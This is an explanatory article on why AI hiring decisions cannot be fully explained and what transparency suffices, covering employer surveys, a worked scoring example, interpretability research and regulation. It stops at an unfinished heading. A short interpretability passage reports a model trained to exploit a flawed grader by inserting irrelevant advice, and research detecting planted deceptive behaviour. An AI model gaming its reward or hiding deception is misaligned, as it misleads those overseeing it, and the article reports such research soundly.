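# Explaining AI decisions in hiring: why full explanation is out of reach and what counts as appropriate transparency

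## What it means to explain an AI hiring decision

Many employers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to read, score and rank job applications, and some let software reject applicants before anyone on staff has seen their applications. An applicant rejected this way may reasonably ask why, and in a growing number of places the law requires the employer to answer. How hard that is depends on the software, because some hiring tools are formulas that anyone could check by hand, while others rely on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Nobody can yet fully explain how such a model reaches a particular output. The employer can still give a partial explanation, so the practical question is which partial explanation is enough, for whom, and for what purpose.

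*Transparency* means making information about an AI system and its use available to the people who need it, including that the employer uses one. An *explanation* is a narrower account of why a system produced an output, or why someone made a decision, for a particular person and purpose. The decisions that most need explaining are *adverse outcomes*, which deny someone an opportunity or reduce their access to it. In hiring, these are usually rejections.

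### Where AI enters hiring

Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz (2022), in *Is AI recruiting (un)ethical?*, define AI recruiting as any procedure for recruiting or selecting candidates that uses AI. They divide the process into outreach, screening, assessment and facilitation (tasks such as scheduling). The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) divides it similarly into sourcing, screening, interview and selection. Tools that word job adverts or book interviews can affect who applies and how smoothly the process runs, but they don't reject candidates. Most of the tools whose decisions need explaining are used in screening and assessment.

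The most familiar of them is the CV screener. It first parses the CV, extracting job titles, dates, qualifications and skills into fields that software can compare, and then scores the result against what the employer wants. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the usual sequence in *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). After a person applies, the system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. High scorers may go on to an interview, while applicants who score below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter can review their applications.

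Some employers first ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. Recruiters call these "kill questions", according to the ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the regulator's 2026 report on automated recruitment. A "no" ends the application automatically, but there is little to explain because the software applies one fixed rule.

Tests and games come next. The ICO describes a company that gets around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. The company asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. Employers like such tests for early-career jobs because applicants' CVs contain so little. The employer does not always decide in advance what counts as a good result. Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz point out that a machine-learning system can instead analyse data on a company's current top performers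 to identify which characteristics go with success.

Software also scores interviews, either from written answers or from transcripts of a recording. Some employers that spoke to the ICO used tools that predict a candidate's personality type from the language, tone and content of their speech. In 2022, Hunkenschroer and Kriebitz also listed face recognition software for video interviews. The ICO saw no employer using AI to process biometric data, for example to detect emotions, but it spoke to only a few dozen employers.

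Language models have widened the range of hiring systems again. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, first published guidance on workplace assessment tools in 2023, when the main concern was systems that score or rank people using past data. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) rewrites that guidance, with contributions from vendors such as Workday and LinkedIn, to cover models that summarise candidates and conduct conversational interviews. It also covers *agents*, which carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. A recruiting agent might search for candidates, write to them, arrange interviews and then rank the people who reply. A language model can assess an application in prose as well as in numbers, and it does not always give the same application the same assessment.

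### How many employers use these tools

The most useful recent figures come from a December 2025 survey by SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) professionals, of its research panel. Some 27% of respondents said their organisations used AI in recruiting, and 39% said they used it somewhere in HR. These figures are rough because SHRM did not weight the answers and reports two sample sizes, 1,908 in the body of the report and 1,722 in the notes on method. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since big employers also tend to receive more applications, a jobseeker's chance of encountering one of these tools is probably higher than the share of employers using them.

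However, "using AI in recruiting" can mean something as harmless as writing job adverts. Randstad (2025), a staffing company that polls German HR managers with the ifo economics institute, asked firms that use AI in recruiting what they use it for. Most (70%) used it to write job adverts, while only 33% used it to analyse CVs or questionnaires, 31% to pre-select applicants, and about 6% to run interviews by chatbot. For HR as a whole, *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, reports that 18% of the German workplaces surveyed in 2025 used AI regularly and another 7% were running pilots.

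Some published figures are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports, from a March 2026 survey, that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. MyPerfectResume sells help with CVs, and it surveyed 1,000 American HR employees involved in hiring and workforce decisions, so its sample and question both differ from SHRM's. SHRM's figure is the safer guide to how common the tools are, and Randstad's breakdown shows that only some of them affect the choice between applicants.

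### From a score to a decision

A score leads to a rejection only because someone has attached that consequence to it. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a typical case. A hiring manager sets the personality types, behaviours or skills the employer wants. The tool calculates an overall "fit" score for each candidate, emails a rejection to everyone below a pass mark, and ranks the rest. Managers invite the highest scorers to interview and reject the others without considering every application. They make the final choice after meeting candidates face to face.

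People make decisions throughout this process. Somebody chooses the traits. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* notes that, for fit scores in general, recruiters also set the weights, which determine how much each feature counts towards the total. If a system instead learns its criteria from top performers, somebody has decided who those performers are. Somebody also chooses the pass mark, often based more on capacity than on merit. A company with 10,000 applicants and 100 places has to shorten the list, and raising the pass mark does this without making any applicant less suited to the job.

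These choices fall to different organisations. The *developer* (called the provider in EU law) builds or sells the system, and the *deployer*, here the employer, uses it to make decisions. Gray and Rice add the company that supplies the general-purpose model on which a developer builds. The employer may know exactly why it set the pass mark where it did but have very little idea how the product arrives at a score, and the reverse may be true of the developer.

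The amount of human judgement in the final decision also varies, even within one round of hiring. In a case study from the ICO, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. So green candidates get a person's judgement, while red candidates are in effect rejected on their score.

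Employers who misjudge what their hiring software does will struggle to explain it to anyone else. Most of the employers that the ICO approached believed their tools only supported decisions. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report, the regulator contacted 37 employers and concluded that 16 were probably letting software decide. These figures don't give an estimate for the whole economy, because the ICO picked employers it already thought likely to use such tools. Its evidence also came from voluntary conversations and documents, and the report's summary, *Recruitment rewired*, states that this was not an audit or an investigation.

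### One applicant, two systems

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. An employer scores every application with this formula:

Score = 20 + 3 × years of relevant experience + 0.4 × test mark + 2 × required skills matched − 0.5 × months of career gap

Anyone who scores below 70 is rejected. One applicant has four years of relevant experience, a test mark of 60, six of the required skills and a ten-month gap in her career.

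| Part of the score | Her figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | the same for everyone | 20 |
| Relevant experience | 4 years | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Test mark | 60 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 |
| Required skills matched | 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Career gap | 10 months | −0.5 × 10 = −5 |
| Total | | 63 |

She scores 63, and the employer rejects her.

The weights are made up, but the penalty for a career gap has some basis in practice. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 51% of employers said they use AI to flag "risky" applicants. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* gives job hoppers and people with career gaps as examples. Given who ran the survey, this is weak evidence of how often it happens, but enough to show that such a penalty is plausible.

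The formula is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. In a second version of the case, the employer uses a language model to assess applications instead. This is a *black-box model*, one whose calculation people cannot follow because it is too complex or because the model's owner keeps it secret.

### Four things people call an explanation

When the rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the employer could respond in at least four ways, and doing one well does not accomplish the others.

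The company could simply disclose that software scored her application. This is the least demanding response, but companies do not always give it, and managers cannot give it if they do not know what the software is doing. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on the responsible engineering of machine-learning systems, mentions several reports of managers who did not know that a screening tool was automatically discarding many of the applicants for their own vacancies.

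The employer could also describe how the system works in general, including what information it uses, how heavily it weighs each factor, and where the cut-off lies. If the system is the formula, the employer could publish all of it on a careers page. Real notices tend to be much vaguer. The ICO found that candidates could usually tell an automated tool was involved, because they had just used it, but that employers often gave them only general information about the tool or referred them to another company's privacy policy.

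A general description of the system is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't explain why this applicant scored 63. Explaining her score means saying what the system did with her own data, the test mark of 60 and the ten-month gap. This also lets her catch mistakes. If the software misread a date on her CV and counted a gap that never happened, even a full general description would not reveal the error.

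Justification means giving good grounds for the decision. The table above accounts for every point of her score, but it doesn't show whether a career gap is any guide to how well someone would do this job, or why the cutoff is 70. Answering those questions takes evidence about the work and how past recruits performed, which the formula doesn't contain. An employer can also justify its decisions better than it can explain them. For example, it might show that people who score well on its language model go on to do the job well, but still have no reliable way to tell an applicant what lowered her score.

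Which of these matters most depends on who is asking. The applicant wants to know whether software judged her, what counted against her, and whether she can correct a mistake or get someone to look again. A recruiter reviewing her application needs to know whether to trust her score. The employer wants to know whether the tool picks suitable people and whether using it is legal. An auditor or a court needs records good enough to test the employer's account, often across thousands of applications.

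People who work with a model may ask about more than the reasons for a single result. *Transparency and Accountability* cites a study in which radiologists asked how an AI system for cancer prognosis compared with human experts, what data it was trained on, what was difficult for it, and whether it had information that they did not. A recruiter has reason to ask the same questions about a hiring tool, especially the last, since a score may be based on a test or recording that the recruiter has never seen.

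## Why a modern AI system cannot be fully explained

An employer may be unable to explain a score for several reasons, only one of which is a scientific limit. In a 2016 paper on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The owner may keep the system secret, the people examining it may lack the training to understand it, or the calculation may be so complex that even experts with full access cannot follow it. Disclosure can solve the first problem and hiring an expert can solve the second, but neither solves the third. A vendor that calls its product too complex to explain could be describing any of the three, so an employer has reason to ask whether an outside expert with full access could explain it.

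*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who knows, or could find out, the reasons for a decision. Under "shallow" opacity, the institution could find out the reasons but tells the person only that the system has decided. For example, the employer with the points formula might refuse to show the rejected applicant how she got 63. Under standard black-box opacity, even the experts don't know the reasons. Under "deep" opacity, the experts could not find them out however hard they tried. A language model has at least the standard kind. Whether its opacity is also deep depends on several separate obstacles.

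### Visible numbers without meanings

A language model converts text into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations and produces a probability for each possible next word. The calculations depend on weights, which work like the 3 and the 0.4 in the employer's formula, but a large model has billions of them. Some developers publish every weight, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model and repeat each step of the arithmetic.

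Repeating the arithmetic reproduces the answer but doesn't give a reason for it. In the formula, the 0.5 multiplies something that a person labelled "months of career gap", but a language model's weights connect unlabelled numbers to other unlabelled numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, points out that engineers specify the learning procedure but not what the model learns. The procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the predictions improve, without anyone assigning a meaning to any weight.

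A neuron is a unit that computes one of the intermediate numbers. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it harder to recover what the numbers mean. The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons and that these patterns overlap, so the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

A toy model with two neurons shows how this could work. Suppose it has to keep track of three facts about an applicant:

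| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 1 | 0 |
| Nursing qualification | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fluent French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A reading of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean nursing or French, and you need to read both neurons to tell which. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. If an applicant has all three, the values add up to zero and the model detects none of them. Real models have far more neurons, so they can hold a very large number of patterns that barely interfere with each other.

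Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, an expert who inspects a screening model shouldn't expect to find a single neuron for career gaps and read off its value.

### Inputs that work in combination

The employer's formula deducts five points from any applicant with a ten-month gap. Suppose the employer changes the rule so that the deduction applies only to people with less than five years of experience. The applicant has four years, so she still scores 63. A fifth year would add three points for experience and remove the five-point deduction, raising her score to 71, which is above the cut-off. Under the original formula, the same extra year would have raised her score only to 66.

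A year of experience no longer has a fixed value. The fifth year adds eight points to her score but would add only three for someone with no gap. There is also no single correct way to divide the eight points between her experience and her gap, because the change depends on both. One rule like this is easy to state, but a language model doesn't work from a list of rules, and the effect of a phrase in a CV may depend on almost anything else in the application.

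A complete account would have to cover all these combinations, so for a large model it would be about as unreadable as the model itself. Any account short enough to use must leave something out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured this loss in *Circuit Tracing* by diagramming the steps a model took to complete an acronym. A diagram with 236 elements had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that it left no influence on the answer unexplained. Cutting it to 55 elements lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Even the 27-element diagram covers only a few letters of output and is longer than most rejected applicants would want to read.

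### Training histories and rival models

Developers sometimes explain a model's behaviour by its training, which can account for a tendency but seldom for one particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to score well with a flawed automatic grader. Among its known quirks, the grader gave higher scores to answers that told people to vote or to call the emergency services. When someone asked for the top law schools, the model listed five and then changed the subject. Of 50 continuations generated from that point, 42% mentioned calling 911 and 56% encouraged the reader to vote.

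The training history explains why irrelevant advice appears, but not why a given run produced one piece of advice rather than the other, since that depends partly on a random draw. Similarly, if a screening model learned from past hires who rarely had career gaps, that might explain a general tendency to mark gaps down, but it would not establish that a particular applicant lost points for hers.

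The reasons also depend on which model the employer happened to buy. Suppose a second vendor offers this formula, with no term for career gaps:

Score = 15 + 3 × years of relevant experience + 0.4 × test mark + 2 × required skills matched

The applicant again gets 15 + 12 + 24 + 12 = 63, and the employer again rejects her. Suppose also that both formulas are equally good at predicting which recruits do well. Her career gap lowered her score by five points under the first formula but made no difference under the second. Each explanation is true of its own model. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

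Neural networks, including language models, can also produce the same output through different internal algorithms, as Barez and colleagues note. These differences have limits. Researchers have found similar patterns of computation in many models, though the evidence that models converge on the same internal representations is weaker. An employer can therefore be accurate in telling a candidate that "your career gap counted against you", even though an equally accurate tool might have ignored the gap.

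### How far research into model internals has come

The field that tries to work out what models compute is called mechanistic interpretability. One of its main tools, the *sparse autoencoder*, addresses overlapping concepts directly. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

Activity ≈ strength₁ × pattern₁ + strength₂ × pattern₂ + …

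The training procedure penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many entries at once. Researchers then label each entry according to the passages of text that activate it. The method has produced millions of entries, many much easier to interpret than single neurons. Researchers have also changed models' behaviour by strengthening or suppressing some entries.

If researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half the dictionary's entries stay the same, according to Barez and colleagues, though the common and clear ones tend to survive. Entries can also miss cases they appear to cover. In one example, an entry for words starting with S does not respond to "short" because a more specific entry does. An entry labelled "career gap" might fail in the same way on a CV that mentions parental leave, and an auditor relying on the label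 would not notice the failure.

*Circuit tracing* goes further by trying to follow the steps from input to output. Researchers replace part of the model with a stand-in built from interpretable entries, run a piece of text through it and diagram which entries influenced which. They then test the diagram by changing those entries in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Swapping the Texas entries for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the middle step. But they also found a path directly from Dallas to Austin. Several paths ran in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated, so even the answer to a simple question rarely has a single cause.

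This impressive work covers a small part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they estimate that their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested a stand-in for a small 18-layer model, leaving out prompts on which the model was already very confident. The stand-in chose the same next word as the model 50% of the time. To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the stand-in match the model exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, and on some prompts they make up nearly the whole diagram.

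A second gap probably matters more for hiring. Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one part of a text to another, but circuit tracing does not explain how the attention patterns arise. In one test, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The diagram showed that the model answered "B" because something had marked B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. A tool that compares a CV with a job description must constantly relate distant passages, so tracing could easily miss the step that an applicant most wants explained.

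Newer work has not closed these gaps. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that finer-grained methods such as circuit tracing can need more computing power than is practical for the most advanced models. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with long, multi-step reasoning. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted its behavior in changed circumstances no better than agents that saw only transcripts.

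Researchers have had more success answering narrow questions about a model than explaining it fully. For example, they have used a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted deceptive behaviour that ordinary tests missed. They did not need a complete account of the model because they were looking for one specific behaviour.

### What feature attributions can miss

An employer that can't follow a model's workings can still use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One widely used kind, *feature attribution*, gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, measured against a *baseline* such as the average applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods can do no better than guessing how the output would change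 if an input changed, which is a common use for them.

The proof covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's effect. Both properties sound desirable, and two standard methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have them.

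Two models can give an input the same attribution yet respond in opposite ways when that input changes slightly. Suppose both models score applicants using only a test mark. Each gives an applicant with a mark of 60 a score of 63, and each gives applicants an average score of 68. Completeness then forces the mark's attribution to be 63 − 68 = −5 in both models. But near a mark of 60, a slightly higher mark would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any attribution and any pattern of behaviour close to the applicant, some sufficiently flexible model has both.

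Their main theorem expresses this as a limit on accuracy. Suppose a recruiter uses attributions to judge whether a higher mark would raise an applicant's score. The recruiter is right at one rate for models where it would, and at another rate for models where it wouldn't. In the worst case, the two rates add up to no more than 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's own value, with some baseline cases outside that range, so the proof does not cover yes-or-no inputs. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and differently elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but the employer's original formula does not, because each input has the same effect everywhere. For a model like that formula, attributions show what changing an input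 would do. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope also work for extremely small changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues then checked whether real models behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on data in tables, which is closer to what many hiring tools use. The networks were small, and the results don't show that every attribution is misleading, but they do mean that a negative attribution for an applicant's test mark isn't enough reason for an employer to tell her to improve it.

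The alternative is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a model with ten inputs whose output never jumps sharply, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. That many runs takes little computing power for a simple scoring model but could take a lot for a large language model.

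### Obstacles of principle and of technique

Whether anyone could fully explain such a model depends partly on what "fully" means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a mechanistic explanation as always specific to one behaviour and one range of examples. On that view, an explanation can cover how a language model scores CVs for nursing jobs, for example, but not the model in general. A full explanation of that behaviour would identify the internal quantities that produced each score, what they represent and how they combine. It would also leave nothing about the behaviour unexplained, correctly predict what happens when someone changes those quantities, and be short enough for a person to follow. The employer's formula meets this standard, but no language model does, and a human recruiter wouldn't either.

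*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in principle, an explanation detailed enough to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, will be too complex for most people to follow. It also argues that post-hoc methods, which often build a simpler stand-in for the original system, face a dilemma. If the stand-in were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box, and if it isn't, users don't know where it goes wrong. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify a system's outputs, much as doctors have safely prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. Such verification could justify using a hiring tool, but it wouldn't explain any individual rejection.

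Others see more room for progress. Barez and colleagues write that current designs permit superposition but that neural networks need not have it. Developers have started building models that limit it, though so far these are tiny. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) have five layers, were trained on simple stories, and lack abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world. Ameisen and colleagues expect better methods for attention to fill some of the gaps in circuit tracing. Bilodeau and colleagues, despite their theorems, write that the goals of interpretability are "not impossible to achieve", though they may require new methods.

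The argument that explanation is impossible in principle is strongest for a complete explanation of a model. If a model's behaviour is complex, no future technique will fit all of it into a page, and Barez and colleagues themselves describe the translation from network to human-readable account as "inherently lossy". But the reasons for one decision can be much simpler than the model that made it, and better tools could make those reasons easier to find. Some questions don't need new tools. To investigate whether the career gap lowered the applicant's score, the employer can remove the gap from her application and run the model again, several times if its answers vary.

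## Deciding how much explanation is enough

An employer that can give only part of an explanation has to choose which part. Governments tend to ask for "appropriate" transparency. In three well-known texts that make this term more specific, the amount an organisation should disclose depends on who will receive the information and what they need it for.

### What official texts mean by "appropriate"

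The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, covers explanation in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. Under this principle, organisations should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". They should tell people when they are dealing with AI, including at work, and help them understand decisions that affect them "where feasible and useful". They should also give anyone harmed by a decision enough information to challenge it. The OECD attaches no feasibility condition to this last duty, so an employer that finds its tool hard to explain should still give a rejected applicant enough information to challenge the decision.

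The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, builds on the OECD's work and sets out a non-binding principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability". The explanation should be proportionate to the risk, so software that rejects people needs more explaining than software that books their interviews. It should also suit its audience. In the white paper's example of a self-driving car, engineers need to understand how the car makes decisions to test and improve it, while a passenger may need to know only enough to use it safely. After a crash, a regulator may need to know how the system works to decide who was responsible. The government's later guidance on recruitment suggests that, before buying a tool, employers work out how they will tell applicants about it.

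Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to ensure "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" so that deployers can interpret the output and use it properly. The developer's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. Article 13 does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, and even then a developer could comply fully without telling applicants anything, since applicants' rights come from other laws.

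The OECD and the UK government also take into account what is technically achievable. An employer could exploit this by buying a tool that nobody can explain and then claiming that no further explanation is possible. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, addresses this in *The principles to follow*, which says organisations should first consider what a person ought to know about a decision so that they can then choose a suitably explainable model.

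### What each purpose requires

People want explanations of hiring decisions for at least six purposes, and each requires different information. The example in the table is the applicant who scored 63 under the employer's formula, which had a pass mark of 70.

| Purpose | Who usually has it | Least information needed | In this applicant's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the rejection | Applicant | The result, the standard it missed and the main reasons | She was 7 points short, and her career gap cost her 5 |
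| Correct an error | Applicant | The data the system used about her and where it came from | 4 years of experience, a test mark of 60, 6 skills and a 10-month gap, with the dates taken from her CV |
| Contest the decision | Applicant or her adviser | The rule, the grounds for it and someone who can change the result | Each month of gap costs half a point; the employer's evidence that gaps matter in this job; a contact for review |
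| Do better next time | Applicant | Changes she could make and how much each would help | Two more required skills and another year of experience would take her to 70 |
| Supervise the tool | Recruiter | What the score measures, how accurate it is and when it tends to go wrong | Whether the software reads CV dates reliably and how well scores predict performance in this job |
| Detect discrimination | Auditor or regulator | Results for all applicants, broken down by group | Everyone's scores and outcomes, including whether the gap penalty falls more heavily on women |

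Information that helps with one purpose does not necessarily help with another. To spot a misread date, the applicant needs to see the four figures but not the weights. An auditor looking for discrimination could have the whole formula and still not know whom it tends to reject, because that also depends on who applies. A separate section covers the statistical tests for discrimination.

The table also shows why a true reason can mislead on its own. If the employer wrote only that her career gap had counted against her, she might conclude that she would have passed without it. In fact, she would have scored 68 and still been rejected.

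When the employer uses a language model instead of the formula, some rows remain easy to fill in. The employer can tell her which documents the model received, give her a contact and compile results by group. It will have much more trouble telling her why she was rejected or what she should change. Errors may also be harder to correct, because a model that reads the whole CV may not produce a list of extracted dates for her to check.

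### The UK regulator's types of explanation

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have turned purposes like these into practical guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The guidance has been under review since a new data law received Royal Assent in June 2025, but its categories are still useful. One part of it, *What goes into an explanation?*, describes six types of explanation.

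A *rationale* explanation gives, in plain language, the reasons for the decision, such as the points the applicant gained and lost. A *data* explanation covers the details about her that went into the decision and the data that developers used to train and test the model. A *responsibility* explanation identifies who built and runs the system and whom she should contact for a human review. These three would meet most of an individual applicant's needs.

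The other three mainly concern whether the system should be used. A *fairness* explanation covers the steps the employer took to avoid bias and whether this person was treated equitably. A *safety and performance* explanation covers accuracy and reliability, and an *impact* explanation covers the employer's efforts to anticipate and monitor effects on applicants and society. The ICO does not expect every recipient to get all six, and advises organisations to choose according to the decision and the audience, with particular thought for children and vulnerable people.

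Within each type, the ICO separates information about the process from information about the outcome. Process information includes how the employer tested its tool for bias, and outcome information includes how the tool treated a particular applicant. Employers will usually find process information easier to supply, because they can write it once and send it to everyone. But the ICO considers both kinds necessary to justify a result to the person it affects.

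### Choosing a few reasons

Even a good rationale explanation leaves things out, and most people want it to. In a 2017 review, the computer scientist Tim Miller found that everyday explanations are selective, meaning that people expect the significant causes, not all of them. They are also contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and social, because one person gives them to another, who may have follow-up questions.

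The contrast affects which reasons matter. Suppose a friend of the applicant applied for the same job with five years of experience, a test mark of 70, six matching skills and no career gap. The friend's score is 20 + 15 + 28 + 12 = 75. If the applicant asks why her friend passed and she didn't, the 12-point difference consists of 3 points for experience, 4 for the test and 5 for the gap. Skills don't explain any of the difference, because both matched six. But if she asks why she missed the pass mark, skills may be part of the answer, since matching four more would have raised her score to 71.

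Being selective also lets the employer be evasive. It could truthfully tell her that her friend had more experience and a better test mark but never mention the gap, which made the largest difference. The honesty of a short explanation depends on how its contents are chosen, so the employer should settle the comparison in advance and report the factors that mattered most, including any it would find awkward to defend.

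### Whether a reliable tool needs explaining

Some philosophers doubt that explanation deserves this much attention. They argue that where people understand a field poorly, testing whether something works matters more than explaining how it works. Most of their examples come from medicine, where doctors have long relied on drugs they don't fully understand. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

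On this view, developers should test an AI system on a specific task against the best alternative, and people should use it only for that task. Insisting on a simpler but less accurate system could also lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice" but defends them, partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate system does little for patients if their doctors won't use it.

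The argument is weaker in hiring. A patient and a doctor both want the correct diagnosis, so the patient benefits from an accurate system even if nobody can explain it. A rejected applicant gains nothing from a tool that is good at picking other people. It is also harder to check whether a hiring tool works, because the employer sees how its recruits perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the employer rejects most applicants with long career gaps, it may never collect enough evidence to learn whether doing so is a mistake.

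Explanation can't replace testing, even for a formula that anyone can follow. Evidence that a tool works for sales jobs doesn't justify using it to choose nurses.

### The comparison with human recruiters

A related objection is that people demand more explanation from software than from each other. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that human decisions are much less transparent than they seem. People can give reasons for a decision, but they often construct those reasons afterwards and may not know what influenced them. Even judges, who have to give reasons, have wide discretion, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

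Even an empty reason can persuade people. Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people trying to jump a photocopier queue succeeded more often when they added "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in the queue. An employer that tells an applicant it rejected her "because other candidates were a closer match" gives a similarly empty reason, since it could say this to almost anyone it rejected.

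Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to laws and guidelines that treat disclosing a system's inner workings as the ideal, when nobody expects a judge to describe the activity of their neurons. They would accept the kind of reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted and roughly how much. One of their examples, from car insurance, uses pluses and minuses to show how much each factor raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk of an accident. The format is sensible, but it assumes that someone can reliably obtain the pluses and minuses, which the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to doubt.

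Psychologists have found a similar double standard among the public. In three experiments, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers suggest this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people and AI systems are both opaque but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble each other, Hill argues, so their hidden processes go wrong in fairly predictable ways. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before, even while the explanations they produce sound normal. Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since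 two recruiters can disagree about the same CV, but the point about unfamiliar errors is a good one. An employer can train its staff to watch for prejudice against mothers, but it might never think to check whether a model gives candidates lower scores because of the layout of their CVs.

Scale makes this worse. If many employers use the same screening tool, one hidden quirk could get an applicant rejected by all of them, whereas a recruiter's quirks affect only the applications that recruiter reads. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect millions, as a supreme court's do, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever decides. That is right, but few recruiters make decisions that affect so many people.

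Some people also need technical details that an applicant can do without. The Boeing 737 Max had an automatic stability system that relied heavily on a single sensor. On Lion Air Flight 610, the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the aircraft's nose down, and 189 people died. One could fairly say the system acted as if the plane were climbing too steeply, but engineers trying to prevent another crash need to know about the sensor. Similarly, if hiring software misreads dates in two-column CVs, the applicant needs to know that it got her dates wrong, and the developer needs to know that the layout caused the error.

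Equal treatment could also mean asking more of human decision-makers. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a "symmetry thesis", arguing that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they don't understand, whether or not a machine is involved. By contrast, DataIQ's *Turing and ICO publish first joint guidance on AI* reports that most members of a citizens' jury that the ICO helped commission thought AI explanations should resemble human ones in settings where people would usually explain themselves. That standard would do little for jobseekers, since recruiters often reject people without explaining how they assessed them.

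How much explanation applicants get should depend more on what is at stake for them and what the employer can readily find out than on how much recruiters currently explain. An employer can rerun a model with a career gap removed from the application, but a recruiter who has seen the gap can't reassess the application as if they hadn't. When a check is that easy, it is reasonable to expect a fuller explanation of the software's decision than of a recruiter's.

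### Explanations that let people act

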